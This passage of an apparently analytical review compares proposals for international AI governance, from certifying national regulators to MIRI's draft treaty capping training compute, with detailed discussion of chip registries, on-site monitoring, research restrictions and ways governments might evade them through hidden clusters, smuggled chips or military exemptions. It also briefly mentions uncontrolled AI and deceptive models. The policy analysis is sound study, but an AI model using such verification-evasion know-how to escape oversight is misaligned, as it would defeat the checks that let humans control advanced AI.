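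The review also gives a practical reason to begin with standards. It cites von Ingersleben, who found that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. An agency would need to do the fairly technical work of measuring whether a model can write malware, and also decide how much of that ability is too much, which is partly political.

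### Four institutions in place of one

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) first identifies eight functions that might need to be carried out internationally, then divides them among four possible institutions, which could be new or could grow out of existing organisations. Its eleven authors include Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

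| Institution | Functions | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | The climate panel, IPCC |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips | The aviation body ICAO, the Financial Action Task Force, the IAEA |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire frontier AI and give more countries access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |
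| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research | The physics laboratory CERN |

Ho and colleagues had doubts about all four. They thought the Commission was worth having but might find too little research to assess. The latest IPCC assessment had drawn on 14,000 scientific papers, and the literature on the risks of advanced AI was small by comparison. Governments might also try to influence the findings. The UN's Scientific Panel now does much of what they envisioned for the Commission, under a similar rule against telling governments what to do.

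The Governance Organization comes closest to an "IAEA for AI". Its main difficulty would be keeping its standards current, because international bodies write standards slowly and AI changes quickly. It would also struggle to decide which models to cover. The paper cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and the organisation would have many more developers to watch.

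Countries might not join, either. Ho and colleagues described several levels of monitoring, from governments reporting on themselves, through audits of national regulators, to inspections of large data centres. They expected agreement to become harder as the checks became more intrusive. In a high-stakes treaty, some governments would fear that others were secretly cheating and that inspections would expose their own secrets to an adversary. Automated monitoring of large training runs might ease the second fear. But Ho and colleagues noted that governments had often failed to agree on verification, as with biological weapons, and they wrote only that the organisation "may" carry out monitoring.

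Protecting models from theft is not one of the paper's eight functions. The standards could require it, since the paper lists protection against copying a model's weights as an example of responsible practice. But the paper mostly treats theft as a danger that the new institutions would create. Researchers at the Safety Project would need access to advanced models, and some might copy the weights or learn how to build a similar model, so companies might refuse to take part. The Project could limit the danger by keeping teams separate and letting many researchers query a model without having its weights. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights, but they could often use an older model.

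The Project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can study the newest systems. The Collaborative would have a harder problem, because it aims to share powerful AI widely without spreading dangerous abilities. It might have to exclude some countries, or admit only those that accept the Governance Organization's rules, making access to AI a reward for accepting oversight.

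Ho and colleagues did not claim that their grouping was the best. It separates research from rule-making, which many calls for an agency combine. But they put standards and compliance monitoring in the same body, assuming that whoever writes the rules is well placed to check compliance. That assumption is reasonable if the body only audits regulators, but more doubtful if it has to search for hidden data centres. Maas and Villalobos therefore listed the Governance Organization twice, as a coordinator and as an enforcer.

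### Certifying countries, not companies

A month later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) described in detail a standards body called the International AI Organization (IAIO). The IAIO would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify the countries that met them, while national regulators would deal with the companies. In their review, Maas and Villalobos classify this arrangement, called jurisdictional certification, under policy coordination. Villalobos also co-wrote the IAIO proposal.

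The design borrows from aviation, shipping and finance. ICAO audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related policies. The International Maritime Organization similarly audits governments, and other countries can detain ships from a country that fails or turn them away from their ports. The Financial Action Task Force assesses both a country's laws against money laundering and how well they work in practice, and publicly lists the countries that do worst.

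In each case an international body judges the country, and other countries impose the penalty. Trager and colleagues preferred this arrangement to an agency like the IAEA partly because national regulators can respond faster than the UN Security Council, where the response to a violation often depends on politics.

They offered some evidence that the approach works. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the international body. Aircraft became far more reliable over those 75 years for many reasons, and, as they acknowledged, nobody can easily measure whether money laundering has fallen. The compliance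 figures do suggest that governments will change their laws to avoid a bad rating.

For AI, the IAIO might require each country to issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first for any model above a compute threshold, and the proposal gives 10²⁴ FLOP as an example. The hypothetical hall of 20,000 chips, running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, would reach that in about a day and a half, so the threshold would have to rise over time, as the proposal predicted. The second licence would be for companies that train large models, and the third for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

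Trade rules would make the certificate valuable. Certified countries would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, as well as other goods made using AI from those countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

### How a country could lose its certificate

Suppose Norvania, an imaginary country with two AI developers and one large data centre, applies to the IAIO. Its parliament has passed a law requiring the licences and set up a regulator with 40 staff. The auditors read the law, interview the regulator and ask whether it has the expertise and legal power to enforce the rules. They might pick one licence and ask how the regulator checked the developer's figures, but they do not test the model themselves.

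Norvania passes, so its developers can sell to other certified countries and its data centre becomes eligible to buy advanced chips from them. An exporting country could still refuse for other reasons, because the proposal makes certification necessary but not sufficient for such exports.

Three years later, one of the developers trains a model far above the threshold without a licence. The regulator finds out, but a minister persuades it to do nothing because the company is a large employer. At the next audit, IAIO staff notice that the company is selling a model that does not appear in the licence records.

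Trager and colleagues did not set out a procedure for withdrawing a certificate, but the next steps might resemble ICAO's practice. ICAO's auditors can declare a "significant safety concern", and other countries may help to resolve it. After an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there. Norvania might accept similar help, fine the developer and keep its certificate. In this example it refuses, and the IAIO withdraws the certificate.

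Customs officials and regulators in certified countries apply their own laws, which stop sales of Norvanian AI and shipments of chips to Norvania. The IAIO does not shut down the data centre itself. A German carmaker that used a Norvanian model to develop its braking software would have to find another supplier. Norvania's second developer also loses its foreign customers, even though it has obeyed every rule. This is unfair to the company, but it gives it a strong reason to press the government to enforce the law.

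Restrictions on chips would be easier to enforce than restrictions on AI products, because chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers. A customs officer inspecting a car cannot tell which AI model helped write its software. Trager and colleagues accepted that software would be harder to control than goods.

They also worried that countries might not penalise an uncertified state, because each would lose trade by doing so and could hope that others would act instead. They therefore proposed making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. If France went on selling chips to an uncertified Norvania, France would risk its own certificate. This would make punishing a violator the default, and governments would need political will to depart from it.

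The rule would probably work well against a small country but would be much harder to use against the United States, because countries that cut off American AI and chips would do themselves great damage. The paper recognises that the stricter version of the system could unravel if even a few key markets left. The IAIO might therefore be strict with small countries and lenient with those with the most advanced developers.

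### What certification does for security

The licences would require developers to prevent unauthorised copying of model weights and data centres to have strong defences against attack. National regulators would examine those defences, and the IAIO would assess whether the regulators did so properly.

This resembles the arrangement for nuclear security, except that a country could lose its certificate if it let its companies neglect security. Trager and colleagues described national regulators as a "firewall" between companies and the international body. For example, an American company would not have to show its code to a Chinese citizen who worked for the IAIO.

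Setting standards could still reveal some secrets. To choose a sensible compute threshold, for example, the IAIO needs to know how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of computation. If a company discovers how to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, the threshold becomes too high, but the company will not want to explain why. The paper suggested that a government could recommend a new threshold without giving the technical reason, much as intelligence agencies give the IAEA information without revealing their sources. It said other countries would probably find such a recommendation less persuasive.

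A country with a weak regulator could also ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly. This would spare a small government the cost of building its own testing centre, and foreign customers might trust the results more. The IAIO would come close to inspecting companies, but only at the government's invitation, and the government would still have to impose any penalty.

### Chesterman's agency and the safety side of the IAEA

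Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore has proposed an agency with a more direct role in emergencies. Maas and Villalobos summarise his earlier work as proposing an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would write safety standards, share information about uncontrolled AI systems and warn countries of emergencies. It would enforce a few "red lines" against weapons that lack meaningful human control and AI that people might be unable to control or contain. It would also develop forensic methods for tracing such a system to whoever was responsible.

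Forensic work is a form of verification that begins after damage has occurred. If an AI agent disabled a port's computers, investigators might trace the agent to a particular company or ministry. This could deter a government that expected to be caught, but it would not reveal a dangerous model that had not yet caused any damage. Maas and Villalobos classify this agency as an enforcement body.

In July 2026, as the Geneva Dialogue opened, Chesterman and Hall (2026) proposed a gentler version in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. They called for a blueprint for an international AI agency and objected that Altman's plan for a US-led forum had left out the UN. Chesterman and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, had both been involved in the UN Advisory Body that declined to recommend an agency in 2024.

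The proposed agency would maintain evidence about AI, support common standards for testing, incident reporting and monitoring, and help governments train regulators. It would also give countries a trusted place to share information about the risks of frontier models. It would not license every model. The agency could build on the existing network of national AI institutes, which already works on shared evaluation methods.

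Chesterman and Hall wanted a coalition of willing countries to begin without waiting for a universal treaty or for the United States and China. They mentioned Britain, France, India, Singapore, Japan and the Gulf states, among others. Such a coalition could probably agree faster, but it would have no direct authority over most frontier AI companies. Unlike Trager and colleagues, Chesterman and Hall did not propose trade penalties, so the coalition would have to persuade those companies or rely on each member's own laws.

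The article presents AI as mainly a problem between public authorities and private companies, and only secondarily as one between East and West. This helps to explain its focus on testing and regulators. Better regulators can do a great deal about a company that hides a fault from its government, but much less about a government that helps its companies hide something from other countries. The article does not propose inspections to verify what governments do, or give the agency a specific role in protecting model weights. However, an agency that collected information about frontier risks would need good security of its own.

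Cha (2024), in *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety*, also draws on the IAEA, but on its nuclear safety work rather than its better-known inspections. That work is closer to what most of these designs propose. But an agency that copied only this side of the IAEA would do little about theft and would have no inspectors to look for cheating.

The distinction is easy to lose because researchers use the nuclear comparison for so many purposes. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that researchers apply those lessons to four different problems. Hatz treats domestic safety regulation separately from international institutions and agreements. A good precedent for regulating reactors may therefore not be useful for reassuring a rival state.

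### Belfield's agency and chip treaty

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes separate institutions for checking compliance with safety standards and for penalising non-compliance. An International AI Agency would develop common standards, monitor whether countries and companies met them, and help share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would stop its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant.

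This copies the division of labour between the IAEA and the NPT. The IAEA checks nuclear material, and the NPT restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries that do not accept those checks. The IAEA had existed for more than a decade before the treaty took effect. Belfield likewise expects the AI agency to grow slowly out of cooperation among national testing institutes, and to try inspections only at a late stage.

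The chip agreement would need few members at first, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, whereas each of the sensitive export-controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Countries could not easily prepare for a ban by stockpiling chips, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. The agreement would not affect ordinary electronics, since it would cover only about one in 400,000 chips.

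Belfield's agency would do more verification than the IAIO. It might begin by comparing what companies publish with what they promised. Later it could use remote signals that show whether chips are busy without revealing what they are computing, and eventually send inspectors to random racks to check the equipment for tampering. Belfield describes the difference from jurisdictional certification as a matter of degree. The IAIO could monitor companies if a country asked, while Belfield's agency would still leave much of the testing to national institutes.

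Belfield proposes that national regulators require stricter protection of model weights as models become more dangerous, and that governments agree on common levels of protection. Manufacturers could also build features into chips that make theft harder. The agency would monitor compliance with both these rules and the safety rules, so it would have a role in safety, security and verification.

That combination partly depends on a loose comparison with the IAEA. Belfield calls the agency's standards "safeguards", and describes the IAEA as monitoring the safety and security of power plants to ensure that companies and states comply. But IAEA safeguards concern the diversion of nuclear material, and on safety and security the IAEA mostly advises. Belfield's agency would therefore need wider inspection powers than the IAEA, on which it is modelled.

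Belfield also cites the equipment and electricity needed for training in response to the objection that inspectors cannot check software the way they check uranium. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case.

Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and leave out China because of general hostility, Chinese objections to existing chip controls and fears of espionage. Those controls already deny China advanced chips, and the agreement would at least let it regain access by accepting checks. But until China accepted, the agency would verify the behaviour of countries that already trust each other fairly well. It could still be useful with countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which imports many advanced chips and, when Belfield wrote, had no effective regulation of frontier AI.

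### A government that hides its own programme

Certification can expose a government that regulates badly. An auditor who reads Norvania's licence records may discover that the regulator has too few staff or has ignored an unlicensed model. But if Norvania's defence ministry trained a powerful model without the regulator's knowledge, Norvania would keep its certificate, because the records would be in good order and the regulator would answer every question honestly.

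Trager and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting the certificate to civilian AI, which they defined as all AI except what is built "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. The rules therefore don't cover the ministry's model, and Norvania has not broken them. Other countries can learn from the certificate that Norvania regulates its companies, but not what its armed forces are building.

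The proposal leaves out military AI for sensible reasons. Private companies were developing most of the leading models. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Negotiations over military AI would probably be slow and could delay rules for companies. Experience with civilian monitoring might also help governments design military agreements later.

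However, the boundary between civilian and military AI would be hard to police. As with the UN's civilian-only bodies, a government could put a training run out of reach by transferring it to its defence ministry, and other countries might never find out. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that national AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, and that governments often regulate AI in those areas through unpublished documents. An IAIO auditor therefore could not tell whether Norvania's military models were under strict but secret rules or none at all.

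The proposal says the IAIO could keep a register of who owns advanced chips and where they are, which might help here. It adds that the register would also be useful for governing military AI in future. If exporters had shipped 30,000 chips to Norvania and its licensed data centres held only 18,000, the IAIO would know that 12,000 were somewhere else. Norvania could reply that they belonged to the defence ministry. Exporters might then stop selling it chips, but the IAIO would have no right to inspect.

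Certification therefore suits countries that mainly want to know whether foreign companies are properly supervised, but it would not reassure a government that fears a rival's secret programme. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* lists work on harmonising civilian rules as completed and work on verifying international agreements as continuing. Treaties that cap AI training would depend on such verification.

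## Treaty designs built on verifying limits on AI training

Certified regulators do little to reassure people who think nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. These people include the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. The team fears that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

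*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of training runs, ban some AI research and set up an agency, the Coalition Technical Body, to help verify compliance. The limits would bind governments as well as companies, so a defence ministry could not exempt a model by calling it military.

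### How large a training run can be

The agreement would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would not need to be reported.

The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling is low enough to forbid training another model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Trager and colleagues gave the same figure as an example of where licensing might begin. People could keep using existing models under the agreement. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the ceiling, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Because nobody can recall those copies, the agreement limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

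An inspector can estimate the size of a training run with one formula:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Nvidia's H100, the chip that the agreement uses as its unit of measurement, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 such chips would perform about 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵, operations a second. They would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

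Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. The agreement therefore allows people to keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, without monitoring. For a cluster this small, counting the chips gives a sufficient upper bound on training compute.

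The table uses the draft's assumptions. The last column shows when the coalition should have found and registered clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
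| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Somebody could try to get round the limit by linking many small clusters. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days at 40 per cent utilisation if they worked together efficiently. The agreement therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, have fast connections or work on the same job. It also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, which makes this kind of training harder.

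Better algorithms are a more serious threat to the limit. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After four years of this trend, training a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The 16 chips that would have needed five years to train it could then finish in about three weeks.

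To preserve the original five-year delay, the agency would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. It would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. A cap on computation can therefore last only if research slows too.

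### Finding the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, move it into a declared facility and give the agency a register of the chips. The register would list the chips' types, quantities and locations, with serial numbers where available. Countries would have to update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until the agency had certified their destruction, since otherwise a government could report chips as scrap and repair them elsewhere.

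Owners would keep their property. A large commercial data centre could stay in place and admit inspectors, while a university with 64 chips would probably have to send them to a monitored site and use them remotely.

The deadlines in the draft are not quite consistent. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to consolidate every cluster above 16 chips, but an appendix allows two years to find the smallest ones. The longer period seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues expect a site with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and one with 10,000 to be probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

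Large data centres show up in satellite images, give off heat and need heavy power lines. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. But 16 H100 chips draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric ovens. To find a cluster that small, investigators would need sales records, interviews or a tip from someone who worked there.

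Sales records can miss smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A government that wanted to cheat would be unwise to put 100,000 of them in one building, because satellites could spot it. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would be harder to find and could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days, but it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Small hidden sites are therefore better suited to modest violations than to overtaking the largest developers.

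The agency would also monitor new chips from the factory to the data centre. Production would have to stop wherever monitoring was not possible. Members would normally not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition. As in Belfield's chip treaty, a country would have to accept checks to get the hardware, but MIRI's checks would be much more intrusive.

### Checking what the chips are doing

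A registered chip can still be used for forbidden work. The agreement would let companies keep running existing models to answer customers' questions (inference), but not use the same chips to train a large new model. Members would have to accept continuous on-site monitoring to show which of the two the chips were being used for.

The agency could monitor the chips with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could also restrict how the operator connects the chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, at least with the methods of 2025, so slow cables would let a data centre serve customers but make large-scale training impractical. If the agency could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

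Inspectors can also repeat some of the work. Suppose an operator declares that 4,000 chips spent a certain hour answering questions with an old model. Inspectors pick a few minutes at random, run the same questions through the same model and compare the answers. If the answers match, the operator probably did the declared work. Inspectors also need to check how long the work takes, because if it needs only half an hour, the chips could have done undeclared work for the rest of the hour.

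Companies could allow this check without handing over their models. The test machine could stay inside the data centre and report only whether the results matched. The operator could also record a digital fingerprint of each job as it ran, which would expose any later change to the record without revealing the job's contents. However, both governments would have to trust the test machine, and the fingerprints would not reveal jobs that the operator never recorded.

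*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work while keeping it confidential. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A government that defeated one method would still have to defeat the others. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent.

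Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip makers would need two to five years to develop built-in controls that could resist a competent government. They think engineers could add such controls to existing chips in one to two years, provided the agency already knew where the chips were. Until then, the agreement would depend on inspectors with physical access, which governments and companies are least likely to welcome.

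The agreement makes some concessions to secrecy. The agency could use more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at military and intelligence data centres, although Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair. Inspectors could review training code on site, under supervision, but could not take data away.

The proposed treaty would place much stricter requirements on anyone training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For example, a French start-up planning a translation model of that size would have to show the agency all its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would then visit the data centre to check that the code used only approved techniques, and both would have to give written permission. The agency could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology.

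Both governments would also receive everything the agency learned. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a separate version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more favourable to companies. Its agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, and a company could normally go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days. The US and Chinese governments would then have to trust the agency's judgement, but MIRI's team thinks each will insist on doing its own analysis.

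### Limits on research

The agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, helps people train models outside monitored sites, or improves AI chips. The agency would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. It would encourage research on specific uses such as drug discovery, as long as the research did not make AI more capable in general.

Research is harder to check than large training runs because much of it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study showing that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The agreement allows unmonitored clusters with up to twice that much computing power, so a scientist could work on a banned idea without breaking any rule about chips.

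However, many methods that work in small experiments fail at larger scales. To be sure that a method will work in a frontier model, researchers need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. Monitoring chips would therefore do more to stop people from proving that a new method works at full scale than from inventing it.

For the rest, the agency would have to monitor people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, with someone from the researcher's own government present to prevent misconduct. The officials could also track where the researchers work. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge, so the agency could not watch everyone who might have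 a useful idea.

The United States and China would also place auditors in selected high-risk organisations, including former frontier developers. This resembles Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, but the auditors would represent governments and look for banned research. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, though they work for the US government, not a foreign one.

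Suppose an engineer at a former frontier lab finds a way to run an old model at half the cost, and the lab wants to use it. An auditor notices that the same method would also make training cheaper, and has to decide whether the work is ordinary maintenance or banned research. The agency could write guidance for such cases, but it would need experts who understood the method nearly as well as the engineer did, and those experts would then know how to use it too.

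Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify research limits or discourage violations. An AI system could review a company's code and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to know that the system had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Whistleblowers could receive asylum for themselves and their families, as well as rewards modelled on an American programme that has paid over $2 billion to people who report financial misconduct. Scher also considers sting operations and lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

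Scher informally estimates that legal bans would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Scher calls the figure speculative, and it depends on how seriously governments enforce the bans. If it is roughly right, research limits could keep the compute cap effective for considerably longer, even though the agency would miss some violations.

AI systems may do most of this research before any treaty takes effect. They are harder to find than human experts because people can copy them easily, and small ones run on ordinary computers. But the agency could monitor an AI system constantly without violating a researcher's privacy.

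### Two governments with a veto

The agency's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, which could admit others. The Council would fund the agency, set its policy and appoint its director-general. It could act only by consensus, so either government could block any decision.

The director-general could tighten a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This would let the agency react to a sudden advance in algorithms much faster than a normal treaty body could.

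The need for consensus is a problem when one of the two governments is the suspect. If American intelligence found signs of a hidden data centre in western China, Washington could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval, but China sits on the Council and could refuse to approve the visit. The United States could also block an inspection in Nevada.

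Scher and colleagues base this procedure on a stricter one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. No government has ever used the Convention's procedure, though. MIRI's agreement would also limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, and the inspected government would have to approve the inspectors.

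*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and other countries would elect the remaining ten members. A majority of the council could order an inspection, so neither China nor the United States could block one alone. This would probably make both less willing to join.

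The two-member council also gives other countries very little say, and it could amend the agreement for everyone without their consent. Britain, France and India would have to register their chips and let American and Chinese inspectors approve their companies' training runs, but they would have no vote unless the two powers gave them one. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting who leads in AI, and they expect benefits, diplomatic pressure and sometimes sanctions to bring other countries in. China has asked for almost the opposite, an organisation open to every country.

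Because of the vetoes, American and Chinese intelligence agencies would do much of the real verification. Both governments would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar methods of observation. The agency would collect declarations, coordinate visits and send both governments the results. This might work well between two countries with large spy services, but a smaller member would have to rely on what the two chose to share.

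### Enforcement and withdrawal

A member that suspected a violation could ask for an explanation. The other government would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the Council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. An accused government on the Council could again use its veto.

The agreement would also let a member act outside the Council by taking "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the rules. These range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. The member would normally have to try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, use no more force than necessary and explain its reasons publicly. The other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Council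 would review the action afterwards.

The IAEA has no comparable power. Under this agreement, a single government could decide that the evidence justified an attack. Scher and colleagues argue that states already make such decisions and that open rules would deter cheating and make abuse less likely. They cite past attacks on nuclear facilities in Iran and Iraq as precedents, but note that a precedent does not prove a measure will work.

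Deterrence would be least convincing between the two main members, China and the United States, because both governments know that a mistaken strike on a data centre in either country could start a war between nuclear powers. The legal basis is also weak. The agreement relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training a model counts as an armed attack.

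A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This rule responds to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons. A government determined to leave might refuse to do either. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

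### What is left for safety testers

MIRI's agreement usually regulates a model according to the size of its training run, whereas the company plans of 2026 rely on test results. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal even if it passed every test. The agency would have no reason to look at a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP, even if it behaved badly.

The agreement also assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only need to establish how much computation the developer had used, without having to show that the model was dangerous or prove what its developer intended. Rival governments can agree on the amount of computation more easily than on whether a model is deceptive.

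The agency would still test some models, mainly those trained with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. It could lower the limits if models of that size proved more capable than expected, and it could pause a training run that showed worrying behaviour. But most of its staff would probably be tracking chips, monitoring data centres and looking for banned research.

Safety work would become important again when governments considered ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for doing so, including years of success in solving problems of alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), but they do not specify a decisive test. The Council would presumably have to decide, and either government could keep the halt in place by disagreeing.

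*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the London campaign group ControlAI, also proposes a long halt, a 20-year ban on superintelligence, but would give governments a joint research laboratory and set up an international commission to oversee AI. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, had earlier helped to write a 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would develop advanced AI while its members banned such work everywhere else. A joint laboratory would need a large safety staff to decide whether it should build its next model. It would also hold the world's most powerful models, and governments would have to agree on who could use them.

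### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on companies and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They say it could also help authoritarian governments, because it would gather AI chips in known places and keep track of researchers.

They reply that superintelligence would be worse for freedom, since whoever controlled it might gain unrivalled power. They say that, on the present course, between one and ten people could control it. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral controls. But a government that already spies on its scientists might well welcome a treaty requiring it to do so, and a two-member Council could not discipline China or the United States without that country's consent.

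Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until AI is closer to being dangerous, as some critics would prefer, because nobody can predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability and because waiting gives governments time to build secret data centres. A halt also has to come before dangerous models exist, because afterwards inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

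The agreement assumes that existing models cannot do much to help create superintelligence, which may no longer be true. Scher and colleagues thought it was true in August 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), published in July in the proceedings of a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), still described the agreement as technically sufficient "if implemented today". If Amodei was right in September that AI was speeding up its own development, a company could obey the training ban and still use its existing models to design better algorithms.

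The agency could respond by monitoring what people ask their models to do or by allowing chips to run only approved models, both of which are on Scher's list. Monitoring could expose private conversations and business secrets. Restricting chips to approved models would need secure chip controls that engineers have not finished developing.

AI companies hope that AI can help solve the alignment problem, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that this could work if the industry were much more cautious than it has been. But they doubt that early systems would be both capable enough and trustworthy enough to solve the problem, and they want an agreement that can last in case the plan fails.

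A critic who shares the fears of Scher and colleagues might find the agreement too weak because it leaves the world's chips intact. A country that broke away could start a large training run before anybody could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such an attempt by a decade or more, but it would also end the safe uses of AI that the agreement is meant to preserve. Scher and colleagues think good monitoring and a credible threat of enforcement make this destruction unnecessary.

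Their case for accepting these drawbacks depends heavily on how great the danger is. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, and argue that governments would never accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. Someone who thinks extinction is far less likely could reasonably prefer certification or compulsory testing.

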